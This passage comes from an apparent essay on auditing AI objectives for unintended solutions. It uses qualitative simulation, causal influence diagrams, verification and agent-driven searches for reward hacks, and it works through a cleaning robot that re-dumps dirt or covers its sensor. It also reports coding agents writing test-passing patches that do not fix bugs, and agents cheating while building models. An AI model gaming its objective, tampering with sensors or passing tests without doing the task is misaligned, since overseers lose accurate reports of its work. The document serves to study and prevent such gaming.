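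Deleting the thesis is harmful, but it follows the expected route exactly. The route check passes it because the description does not specify which files the agent may delete. Specifying them would catch the deletion, but a more detailed description is likely to reject more welcome solutions. The backup constraint catches the deletion without restricting how else the agent frees up space.

However, the constraint cannot detect that the agent has changed the monitor, because this leaves every file intact. It would also miss the flipped Lego block, which damages nothing. A label for the intended result would detect both, because in each case the agent satisfies the objective without producing that result. An auditor should therefore use labels to check that the agent has done the job and constraints to check that it has not caused damage. An unexpected route is a good reason to examine a behavior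 more closely, but not enough reason to reject it.

The last behavior in the table passes all three checks, although the running program may crash. Someone has to think of another constraint to catch it, or notice the problem while reading the list.

### Could the designers have written a better objective?

An obvious objection is that these checks make the audit unnecessary. If the designers can specify that space must really be available and that files without backups must survive, they could have put these conditions in the objective. Designers who could completely describe the intended behavior would not need to search for unintended solutions.

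A good objection to any audit that requires a complete description of intended behavior is that engineers rarely write one, even for ordinary machines. *Design Verification Automotive Electrical Circuits* (McManus, Price and colleagues, 1999) covers checking car circuits with the same simulator that AutoSteve uses. Price describes a prototype that compares all the states a circuit can reach with a diagram of the states it should have. It finds reachable states that are missing from the specification and specified states that the circuit cannot reach. Price says the most practical reason the prototype had not moved beyond research was that car engineers were not writing such specifications. The firm later sold a simple form of design verification.

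Recognizing a bad behavior may be easier than specifying a good one. If the designers of the Lego task had seen "red block upside down on the table" in a list of possible behaviors, they would surely have rejected it at once.

The history of FLAME provides some indirect support. Engineers who struggled to describe how a system worked could instead label what it did, then review a report of the differences. This shows that a partial description is easier to provide than a full one, but not that people reliably recognize bad behavior when they see it. No experiment seems to have tested whether they do so for AI objectives.

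People can also fail to recognize a real problem. In one case Price describes, a simulated headlamp cluster lost its ground connection, and eight lamps lit instead of the expected two. The engineer first thought the model was wrong, then examined the directions of the currents and saw that they were flowing back through shared fuses and switches. Dismissing the result as an error would have meant missing a problem that the analysis had found. Problems are also harder to recognize when an entry leaves out the important detail. "Files deleted, disk use falls" could describe deleting either the thesis or a temporary file.

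Another reply is that a useful check may make a poor objective. A learning robot rewarded only when the red block is on the blue one gets no reward until it first succeeds. Rewarding the red block's height lets the robot improve gradually. An objective also has to depend on things the system can measure while it runs. The road robot may have no sensor for oil slicks, but an auditor can include oil in the model and check whether any is left on the highway.

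If a condition would work in the objective, the designers should usually add it. They then have to rank the behaviors again, since the revised objective can have its own unintended solutions.

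## A worked audit of a cleaning robot's objective

This audit of a hypothetical cleaning robot shows how listing, ranking and judging fit together. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and nobody ran a simulator on it.

The objective comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. A vacuum-cleaning agent is scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximize its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses a similar vacuum cleaner as an example of reward hacking. Because the flaw is well known, the example can test whether the steps of an audit lead to it and show what else they turn up.

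### The robot and its four states

The model has four quantities:

- D, the dirt on the floor
- B, the dirt in the robot's bag
- T, the total amount of dirt, which is positive and constant, with D + B = T
- R, the dirt collected so far, which is also the score, at one point per gram

The constraint on the total has the same form as the one that Kuipers uses for the water in the two tanks.

The robot has three actions. If there is dirt on the floor, it can vacuum, which moves all of that dirt into the bag and adds the amount to R. If there is dirt in the bag, it can dump, which moves all of that dirt back to the floor and leaves R unchanged. It can also stop for the rest of the shift. At the start, D = T, B = 0 and R = 0.

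If we leave R out of the states and attach its change to the vacuum action instead, there are only four:

| State | Floor | Bag | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | T | 0 | Vacuum (adds T to R, leads to Clean) or stop (leads to Finished dirty) |
| Clean | 0 | T | Dump (leads to Dirty) or stop (leads to Finished clean) |
| Finished dirty | T | 0 | Nothing |
| Finished clean | 0 | T | Nothing |

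The designers want the robot to vacuum once and stop. But the table also contains a loop, from Clean to Dirty by dumping and back to Clean by vacuuming. Dumping returns all the dirt to the floor, so the next cleaning always collects T. Each loop therefore adds T to the score, and the auditor only needs to know that T is positive, not its value, to conclude that repeating the loop always raises the score.

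If the shift is long enough for a second cleaning, the intended behavior is not even possibly best, because no value of T gives it the highest score. With 10 grams of dirt, stopping after one cleaning earns 10 points and cleaning the same dirt five times earns 50. The five-cleaning run is also a witness. For a real robot, the auditor would still have to check that it can empty its own bag onto the floor.

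The table contains another unintended solution that is easier to overlook. The robot can vacuum, dump and then stop. This earns T points, the same as the intended behavior, but leaves the floor as dirty as it was. Allowing only one cleaning per shift would fix the loop but would not prevent this.

### Recognizing the loop when the score keeps rising

The audit left R out of the states, but a simulator that included it could miss the loop. Kuipers's QSIM marks a cycle only when every quantity has returned to an earlier value, and R never does, so QSIM would keep adding laps until it ran out of computing resources.

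Weld's *Combining Discrete and Continuous Process Models* describes PEPTIDE, a molecular genetics simulator that can handle loops like this. In the paper's example, an enzyme attaches to the end of a DNA chain, digests one segment and floats free, then attaches again. The chain is now shorter, but PEPTIDE ignores differences in quantities such as length when it looks for repetition, so it detects a cycle. It then works out that each round shortens the chain, and replaces the cycle with a continuous process that has the same effect. From that it predicts that the DNA will eventually be gone, without simulating every round.

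Each lap by the robot leaves D and B unchanged and raises R by T. A DNA chain cannot shrink below zero length, but R has no upper limit, so only the end of the shift stops the robot. Weld warns that PEPTIDE cannot recognize every cycle. One reason is that its language for describing processes can describe a general-purpose computer, so PEPTIDE cannot always decide whether a simulation will end.

### Charging for each dump

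Suppose that each dump costs c points. A run with n cleanings that ends with a clean floor includes n − 1 dumps, so its score is

nT − (n − 1)c = T + (n − 1)(T − c)

Another lap changes the score by T − c. As with the pump's electricity, signs alone no longer determine whether the loop pays. With 10 grams of dirt, the scores are:

| Cleanings | Score if c = 3 | Score if c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
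| 2 | 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 38 | 2 |

The loop gains reward at the lower penalty and loses reward at the higher one. Any positive penalty also removes the tie, because a robot that vacuums, dumps and stops earns T − c instead of T.

The auditor may know only ranges for these numbers. The amount of dirt varies from room to room, and c may be uncertain if it stands for something like the electricity that dumping uses. Kuipers subtracts one range from another by taking the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second as the lower bound, and the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second as the upper bound. If T is between 8 and 12 and c is between 2 and 5, then T − c is between 3 and 10. Another lap therefore certainly increases the robot's score, so the objective fails in every room within these ranges.

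If c is between 7 and 11 instead, T − c is between −3 and 5, so a lap could gain or lose points. It gains 5 when T = 12 and c = 7, and loses 3 when T = 8 and c = 11. Further reasoning about these ranges can't settle which will happen, so the auditor has to find out more about the room or the value of c.

Designers who can set c can use the same calculation to choose it. c must be higher than the largest possible amount of dirt. At c = 13, each lap lowers the score by between 1 and 5, so the robot never gains from the loop. At c = 12, a lap in a room with 12 grams would leave the score unchanged, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the intended behavior. Even c = 13 fails if someone puts the robot in a room with 14 grams, because each lap would then raise the score by 1.

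A more natural repair is to deduct one point for every gram dumped. The final score is then the amount of dirt in the bag. A lap adds T and deducts T, so cleaning once earns the same score as cleaning five times, whatever T is. Extra laps waste time and electricity, but every top-scoring run ends with a clean floor.

If T is between 8 and 12, a program that overlooked the shared T would report that a lap changes the score by anywhere from −4 to 4. An auditor would then waste time looking for a room where the loop raises the score.

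### When dumping takes time

So far the robot has dumped its dirt in a single step. Now treat dumping as a gradual process that the robot starts, which is one of Forbus's options for slow actions. Suppose the robot opens its bag and the dirt runs out until the bag is empty, at a rate F that is higher when the bag is fuller:

D′ = F

B′ = −F

F = f(B), where f is an unknown rising function and f(0) = 0

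Suppose the modeler also leaves out D + B = T because it seems redundant. The first two equations imply that D + B never changes, and dumping starts with D = 0 and B = T, so the sum must always be T. But a simulator that checks each constraint separately does not make this deduction.

While the robot dumps, D is rising toward T and B is falling toward zero. The simulator has to decide which quantity gets there first, and none of its checks can tell:

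| Which happens first | Where D ends | Example with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The bag empties | Below T | 7 grams |
| Both happen together | At T | 10 grams |
| D reaches T | Above T | 13 grams |

In all three cases, the dirt on the floor increases while the flow is positive and stops increasing when the flow stops, as the constraints require. But no constraint relates the total that has left the bag to the total that has landed on the floor. Only the middle case is real, and the other two are spurious, like the growing and shrinking swings of the frictionless spring.

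*Model Revision* (Clancy, Brajnik and Kay, 1997) describes tools for tracking down problems like this. According to the paper, modelers almost always leave constraints out of the first version of a model. One of the tools examines the events at a branch and finds which ones always occur together. Here it would report that "the bag empties" and "D reaches T" are unrelated. The modeler would know from everyday experience that they are related, so the report would point to the missing constraint. Once the modeler restores D + B = T, an empty bag means that D must equal T, and QSIM's addition filter deletes the other two cases.

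The spurious cases do not affect the verdict on the original objective, because every lap puts some dirt back on the floor for the robot to collect, so another lap raises the score in all three cases. They matter more once the objective penalizes dumping. With 10 grams of dirt and a penalty of c = 12, a real lap loses 2 points, but a spurious lap that leaves 13 grams on the floor gains 1. The auditor would see a flaw in an objective that works correctly in this room. The list also branches further with every lap, as it did for the spring.

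Restoring one constraint fixes this model, but Yılmaz and Say proved that no general fix exists for models that switch between sets of constraints. This model does so when dumping begins and ends.

The restored constraint can also hide a real problem. In a footnote in the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that an agent rewarded for the dirt it cleans up may bring in a load of dirt each morning. This behavior cannot appear in the robot's list, because T is constant and no action brings in dirt from outside. If the robot can open the door, however, the floor can end up with 13 grams of dirt on it. The constraint removes only false alarms if the room is sealed, but it can remove true ones if the room is open, so an auditor should check whether the room is sealed before adding it.

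### Paying for a clean floor

The later edition's chapter recommends a different objective, such as one point for each clean square at each time step. If the room is a single square, the robot earns a point for every step in which D is zero, including the steps after it has stopped. Dumping can only lose points, and vacuuming immediately and then stopping is best for any amount of dirt, so this objective passes the audit.

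However, Russell and Norvig note that measuring whether the floor is clean is harder than weighing the dirt collected. Suppose the designers install a cheap dirt sensor and give the robot a point for every step when the sensor detects no dirt. The auditor leaves the model unchanged and assumes that a clean reading means D = 0.

The objective still passes, but it should now fail, because a robot that tapes over the sensor may earn a point per step in a filthy room. This behavior is not in the list, and further simulation would not add it. Each state includes only the values of D, B and R and whether the robot has stopped, and the three actions change nothing else. The model therefore cannot represent a taped sensor, which is a simple case of the model-boundary problem.

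Adding the sensor to the model may not help. A modeler would probably write a constraint that the reading rises with the amount of dirt and is zero when there is none, so the reading could be zero only when the floor is clean. The auditor would then seem to have proved that the robot cannot fool its sensor, when the modeler had assumed this by writing the constraint.

The model also needs an action that breaks the link between the reading and D, such as "cover the sensor", which sets the reading to zero and leaves D at T. The list then includes a robot that covers the sensor and stops. If covering takes as long as vacuuming, the two behaviors earn the same score. The chapter also suggests a penalty for electricity and noise. Vacuuming would incur this penalty and covering the sensor doesn't have to, so the robot would earn more by covering the sensor and leaving the floor dirty.

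*Intelligent Agents* warns that designers should define success by the state of the environment, not by the agent's own opinion of how well it is doing, or the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself. This is good advice for choosing what to measure, but a robot that calculates its reward while it works still depends on some instrument to measure the environment.

In some small simulated worlds, agents can exploit a gap of this kind. In one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes every plant look watered. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), Osei trained a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its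 reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty, up to 24. After training, the robot covered two patches of dirt, delivered none to the bin, and reached a count of 23.

Osei also proved an equation that holds for every possible run in this world:

rise in the sensor's count = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt picked up but never delivered

Like the constraint D + B = T, this follows from tracking where each unit of dirt can go, and it applies to all behaviors without anyone listing them. The last two terms add up to exactly the amount by which the sensor overstates the robot's work, so Osei penalized the two behaviors they represent and trained a second robot, which also learned from examples of honest cleaning. That robot covered nothing and delivered two units, but its sensor count rose by three, so it must have finished the run still holding one unit.

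The equation covers only the ways of hiding dirt that exist in Osei's world. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor's count could rise without any change in the three terms on the right.

### What the audit found and missed

| Result | Behavior | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Cleaning, dumping and cleaning again | Dumping was one of the actions |
| Found | Vacuuming, dumping and stopping | Dumping was one of the actions |
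| Falsely suggested | Laps that create or destroy dirt | The modeler left out D + B = T |
| Missed | Bringing in dirt from outside | The modeler assumed a sealed room |
| Missed | Covering the sensor | The model had no sensor |

If the modeler had included only vacuuming and stopping, the two behaviors on the list would have been cleaning the floor once and doing nothing. The original objective ranks these correctly, so it would have passed the audit.

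The modeler only had to include dumping, not foresee the loop. A designer describing the machine would have an ordinary reason to mention dumping, because a vacuum cleaner's bag has to be emptied somewhere. Covering the sensor is not part of the robot's job, so the same designer would probably include it only after thinking about how the robot might cheat.

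## Listing every behavior compared with searching for bad ones

Developers who check AI objectives today do not seem to use envisionments. Many let an AI system search for bad solutions and then read what it finds. Fewer reason from a model of the system, as in an envisionment. These methods differ in whether they cover everything the system could do, how many false alarms they raise, and how much manual modeling they require.

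### Incentives from arrows alone

In AI safety, the causal influence diagram is probably the tool most similar to an envisionment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out, without numbers, which things an AI system could gain by influencing.

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. One node is the agent's decision, at least one is a utility node that stands for the objective, and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow means one thing may directly affect another. An arrow from a fact into the decision means the agent knows that fact before it chooses. The arrows don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a diagram contains less information than a qualitative model.

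One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers do not want it to manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. The arrows are:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions
- posts shown → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Roughly, the agent has one if its choice affects its expected score by way of X, leaving aside the choice's other effects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

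decision → … → X → … → utility

Influenced opinions lie on such a path, so the diagram shows a possible problem. Original opinions do not, because the posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

Suppose that political posts make users angry, other posts leave them calm, and clicks depend only on mood. All three of these cases fit the diagram:

| Clicks per 10 posts, calm user | Clicks per 10 posts, angry user | What earns the most |
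|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Making users angry |
| 3 | 2 | Keeping users calm |
| 3 | 3 | Either, so there is no incentive |

The warning therefore means only that the system might gain by influencing opinions in some direction. A qualitative model with a sign on the last arrow would distinguish these cases.

Everitt and colleagues call their criterion sound and complete. "Sound" means that if there is no path through X, no system that fits the diagram has an incentive to control X. "Complete" means that if there is a path, at least one system that fits the diagram has that incentive. The top row of the table is an example of such a system.

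Several papers on qualitative simulation also use the words "sound", for coverage, and "complete", for a simulator free of spurious behaviors. The logic is similar, but the guarantees differ. Coverage can prove that a variable never reaches some value, whereas soundness in a diagram proves only that the agent gains nothing by influencing the variable, which it may still change as a side effect.

In the paper's repair for the recommender, for example, the designers reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Influencing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to do it. But if a user would have clicked on political posts anyway, the system will still show them, and the user may still get angry.

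Completeness is also easier to achieve in a diagram. An arrow can stand for any function, so the proof can use functions that make the path matter. QSIM's constraints are much more specific, and a combination of them can make a listed behavior impossible in ways that no program can always detect. The diagrams are an example of a language weak enough to avoid that problem and still be useful. However, many warnings will be true of some system that fits the diagram but not of the auditor's own, as in the bottom row of the table.

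For the cleaning robot, a diagram would show that the robot can gain by controlling how much dirt is on the floor. The designers want that, so the result would not lead them to the loop of dumping and vacuuming. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not compare the strength of incentives, that the modeler must know the causal relationships, and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. A diagram with no node for users' opinions cannot reveal an incentive to control them.

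Researchers have since used these diagrams to model reward tampering, deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a training method in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, but MONA limits that incentive to the current step. A cleaning robot trained this way would not dump dirt to collect it later, unless the overseer approved of dumping.

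### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate that they are safe, and that tests alone cannot do this. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

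- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. An envisionment also overestimates what could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way. Since nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, the model can contain a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier has to check all of them.

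The proposal checks a system, or its outputs, instead of the objective. A robot with a bad objective could still pass if the verifier rejected every plan that left the floor dirty. This avoids ranking behaviors by score, but the specification must then exclude every unacceptable behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to reduce the pressure to keep optimizing. The cleaning robot's original score had no maximum, because another lap always added to it.

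Engineers already write adequate world models by hand for some aircraft and self-driving car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this is possible for systems that interact with human users or the world economy, and suggest that AI could write or learn those models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research direction and notes that such models "remain challenging to construct".

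This is also what critics object to most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing library, argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. One of his examples is a proposal to prove that each sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that engineers have known about the practical limits of verification for decades, and that we should be extremely skeptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

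Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A proof's guarantee can shrink quickly as the proof covers more steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is only about 37%.

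They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems weaker than the reply about explicit assumptions, because an agent can succeed by trial and error without having a model that anyone could check. But making assumptions explicit helps only with those that someone has noticed. Nobody could have inspected the assumption that Layzell's circuit board would not pick up radio signals, because nobody had written it down.

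The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a program run by the British research funding agency ARIA. The program originally planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this plan because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann's new thesis for the program, *Safeguarded AI*, says the £18 million went to tools for mathematical modeling and proof instead.

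As of May 2026, Ammann thought it less likely than before that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The program now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the system to be modeled is mostly software. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. An auditor with an envisionment is in the same position, since the simulator lists the behaviors and the auditor has to examine the model.

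### Letting an agent look for flaws

The alternative is to give an agent the objective and see what it does. If the system is software, or has a good simulator, nobody has to write a separate model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people often leave constraints implicit because a human would respect them anyway, but an AI agent is bound only by the constraints the designers implemented. Running the agent in the real environment exposes it to the designers' omissions, but a hand-made model may repeat them.

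Several recent training runs have turned up many problems this way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on training organizations of AI agents by reinforcement learning. Its developers audited the training environments beforehand, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments leaked their answers, for example by leaving the correct solution in a project's version history. Others had ordinary faults, such as tasks with no instructions, so not all the fixes concerned unintended solutions.

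The developers of another language model, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), tried harder to find the flaws before training. They repeatedly had agents try to hack the environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. They also kept checking during training, because the model might discover shortcuts the agents had missed, and gave confirmed hacks no reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of recorded attempts throughout the run, though this figure excludes any hacks the checks missed.

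A single trained agent usually settles on one way of scoring well, so it may not reveal other unintended solutions. Quality-diversity algorithms are designed to return many solutions. In a common version, the designer chooses a few features of behavior and divides their possible values into a grid, and the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring solution it finds for each cell. For the cleaning robot, the features could be the dirt left on the floor and the number of times the robot dumps its bag. The auditor could then look up the highest score the algorithm found with a dirty floor.

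Such a grid resembles a small envisionment with numerical scores attached, and every entry is something the agent actually did in the simulator. But an empty cell means only that the algorithm found nothing there, and behaviors that differ only in features the designer didn't choose end up in the same cell.

### An audit of coding tasks

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much the results of a search depend on the searcher. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. For each task, an AI system writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. The objective is to pass the tests, so a patch that passes without properly fixing the bug is an unintended solution.

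For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and part of the correct patch, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran these patches and compared each one that passed with the correct patch, first checking whether the code was essentially the same and then running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct one.

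| Searcher | Hackable tasks out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three separate runs | 28, 29 and 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all three runs combined | 35 |

An auditor who used only the weaker model would have reported that 22% of the tasks were hackable. With the same tasks and prompt, the stronger model found that 58% were hackable on average. Even its best single run missed at least six tasks that another run found, and nobody knows how many all three missed. Three runs cost about $10, so repeating the search is easy.

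The search also raised false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of these the only passing patches were the correct fix. When Rajan did not show Claude Sonnet 5.5 the correct patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it, because the model had accidentally solved the problem while trying to cheat.

A patch can behave differently from the correct one without being wrong. Rajan applied the same comparison to 873 solutions that other developers had used to train a coding agent. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the correct patch in a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but thought another 32 were wrong. So a search, like an envisionment, can show that a behavior is possible without settling whether anyone should object to it.

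The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, and no person labeled the 169 cases, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the difference between the two searchers is large enough that the general point probably still holds.

### Why an empty search proves little

A search that finds an unintended solution also provides a concrete example of it, such as a patch that passes or a recording of the robot taping over its sensor. As with numerical runs, a search that finds nothing shows only that these attempts failed. If each run independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, twenty runs will all miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The auditor usually doesn't know this chance, and it may be practically zero for a flaw beyond the searcher's ability. In that case more runs would not help, though a more capable searcher might.

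Developers can plant known flaws to estimate how many flaws a searcher misses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build known hacks into an environment so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one. If an agent that is trying to cheat finds only 12 of 20 planted hacks, its failure to find any others is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all 20 would make that evidence stronger, but it would not be proof, because planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws nobody thought of.

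A search can prove that a system has no bad behaviors only if it checks every possible behavior, which it can do when the system has few enough states. The search then in effect lists every behavior.

| Method | Does it cover everything? | Does it raise false alarms? | Does it need a hand-made model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envisionment | Yes, for systems that match the model | Yes, and no simulator can remove them all | Yes |
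| Causal influence diagram | Yes, for incentives, if no node or arrow is missing | Yes, because an arrow can stand for almost any effect | Yes, but only nodes and arrows |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes, if the world model includes every relevant effect | Yes, where the model overestimates what can happen | Yes, unless AI can write it |
| Search by an agent | No | Yes, mostly about whether a behavior is bad | No, if the agent can use the real system or an existing simulator |

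### Can AI write the model?

The main practical advantage of search is that it requires less modeling, but language models may be making modeling easier. The best evidence for this comes from software. TLA+ is a language for describing a program as a set of states and permitted steps. A tool called a model checker then explores every reachable state, sometimes up to a limit, and reports any that break a rule. Writing such a model for one large system used to take experts months.

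*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a program's code, write the TLA+ model and the rules, run the checker and repair the model without human help. The team used it on 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB, and found 249 bugs. Specula reproduced every bug in the real code, so each one has a witness. The team had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68.

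Cheng and colleagues found that AI-written models often omit important behaviors and allow states the real system never reaches. These are the missed and spurious behaviors of qualitative simulation. To catch omissions, Specula records what the real program does and checks that the model allows it. An agent could pass this check by writing a model that allows almost anything, so Specula also runs the model checker to reject invalid states. Cheng and colleagues needed both checks partly because the agents cheat, for example by adjusting a model just enough to match the recordings.

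This would help an auditor a great deal, but it has two gaps. The recordings contain only what the program did while it was being recorded, so a model can match all of them and still omit a behavior. Specula also chooses what to include based on the rules it will check. When it modeled a data structure called a hash map, for example, it left out the hash function because no rule depended on it. This is sensible for finding bugs, but an unintended solution is likely to involve something that no rule mentions.

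Language models do much worse when they have only a written description of the system. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write TLA+ from such descriptions and ran the results through a model checker. The best model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but its specifications passed the checks only 16% of the time. Some passes were empty because the system described never left its starting state or the rule being checked excluded nothing. Stricter grading that excluded these cases lowered the success rate on one fixed set of outputs from 10.0% to 1.7%. A designer who wants to audit an objective before anyone builds the system may have only a written description.

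Repairing a model seems easier than writing one. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave language models faulty planning models to repair. A planning model describes the actions an agent can take and what each one does. The best language model scored 0.87 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. But its repaired models satisfied only 82% of the test plans on average, and 6% in one domain. An auditor could use these repairs as suggestions, then check each one.

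It seems better to have AI write the model and a simulator list the behaviors. Gusicuma and Freitas (2026), in *MechReasoner*, built a simulator that uses the same kind of sign equations as ENVISION, and used it to write 1,120 questions about 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal devices. GPT-5.5, without tools, answered 60.9% correctly. On questions about whether something must follow in every case, which matter most for ruling out a failure, it got every part right only 23.1% of the time. An ordinary program that applied the simulator's rules to the same text answered all 1,120 correctly. Newer language models would probably do better, but an auditor has little reason to rely on them for a step that a simulator can do exactly.

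Gusicuma and Freitas also avoided much of the modeling by converting existing engineering models. They took 12 examples from the standard library of Modelica, a language engineers use for numerical simulation, and built the other six from supported components. They compared the results with 72 numerical runs and found no contradictions in the 341 situations that occurred. Auditors of physical systems may therefore be able to start from existing engineering models, although these will usually describe only the intended device and not everything an agent could do to it.

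With AI, modeling now takes much less work when the system is software that can be run and compared with the model. The evidence is much weaker for physical surroundings, and someone still has to decide what belongs in the model.

### Has anyone tried it on an AI objective?

As of December 2026, there still appears to be no published case of anyone running an envisionment on an AI objective, though a search could miss work that uses another name for it.

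One of MechReasoner's tasks comes fairly close. It presents several plans for repairing a faulty device, along with all the outcomes that could follow each repair and the states that could come directly after those. A plan is unsafe if any of these outcomes or states is unsafe. Otherwise, it succeeds only if every outcome meets the goal by the deadline. The task therefore checks plans against a goal using a complete list of outcomes, although the list extends only one step past the repair.

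Gusicuma and Freitas, however, ask whether a given plan reaches a goal that everyone accepts. An audit of an objective would have to start from the goal, find every plan that satisfies it, and check whether the designers would reject any of them. Gusicuma and Freitas did not set out to do this, and their devices contain no agent that chooses its own plan.
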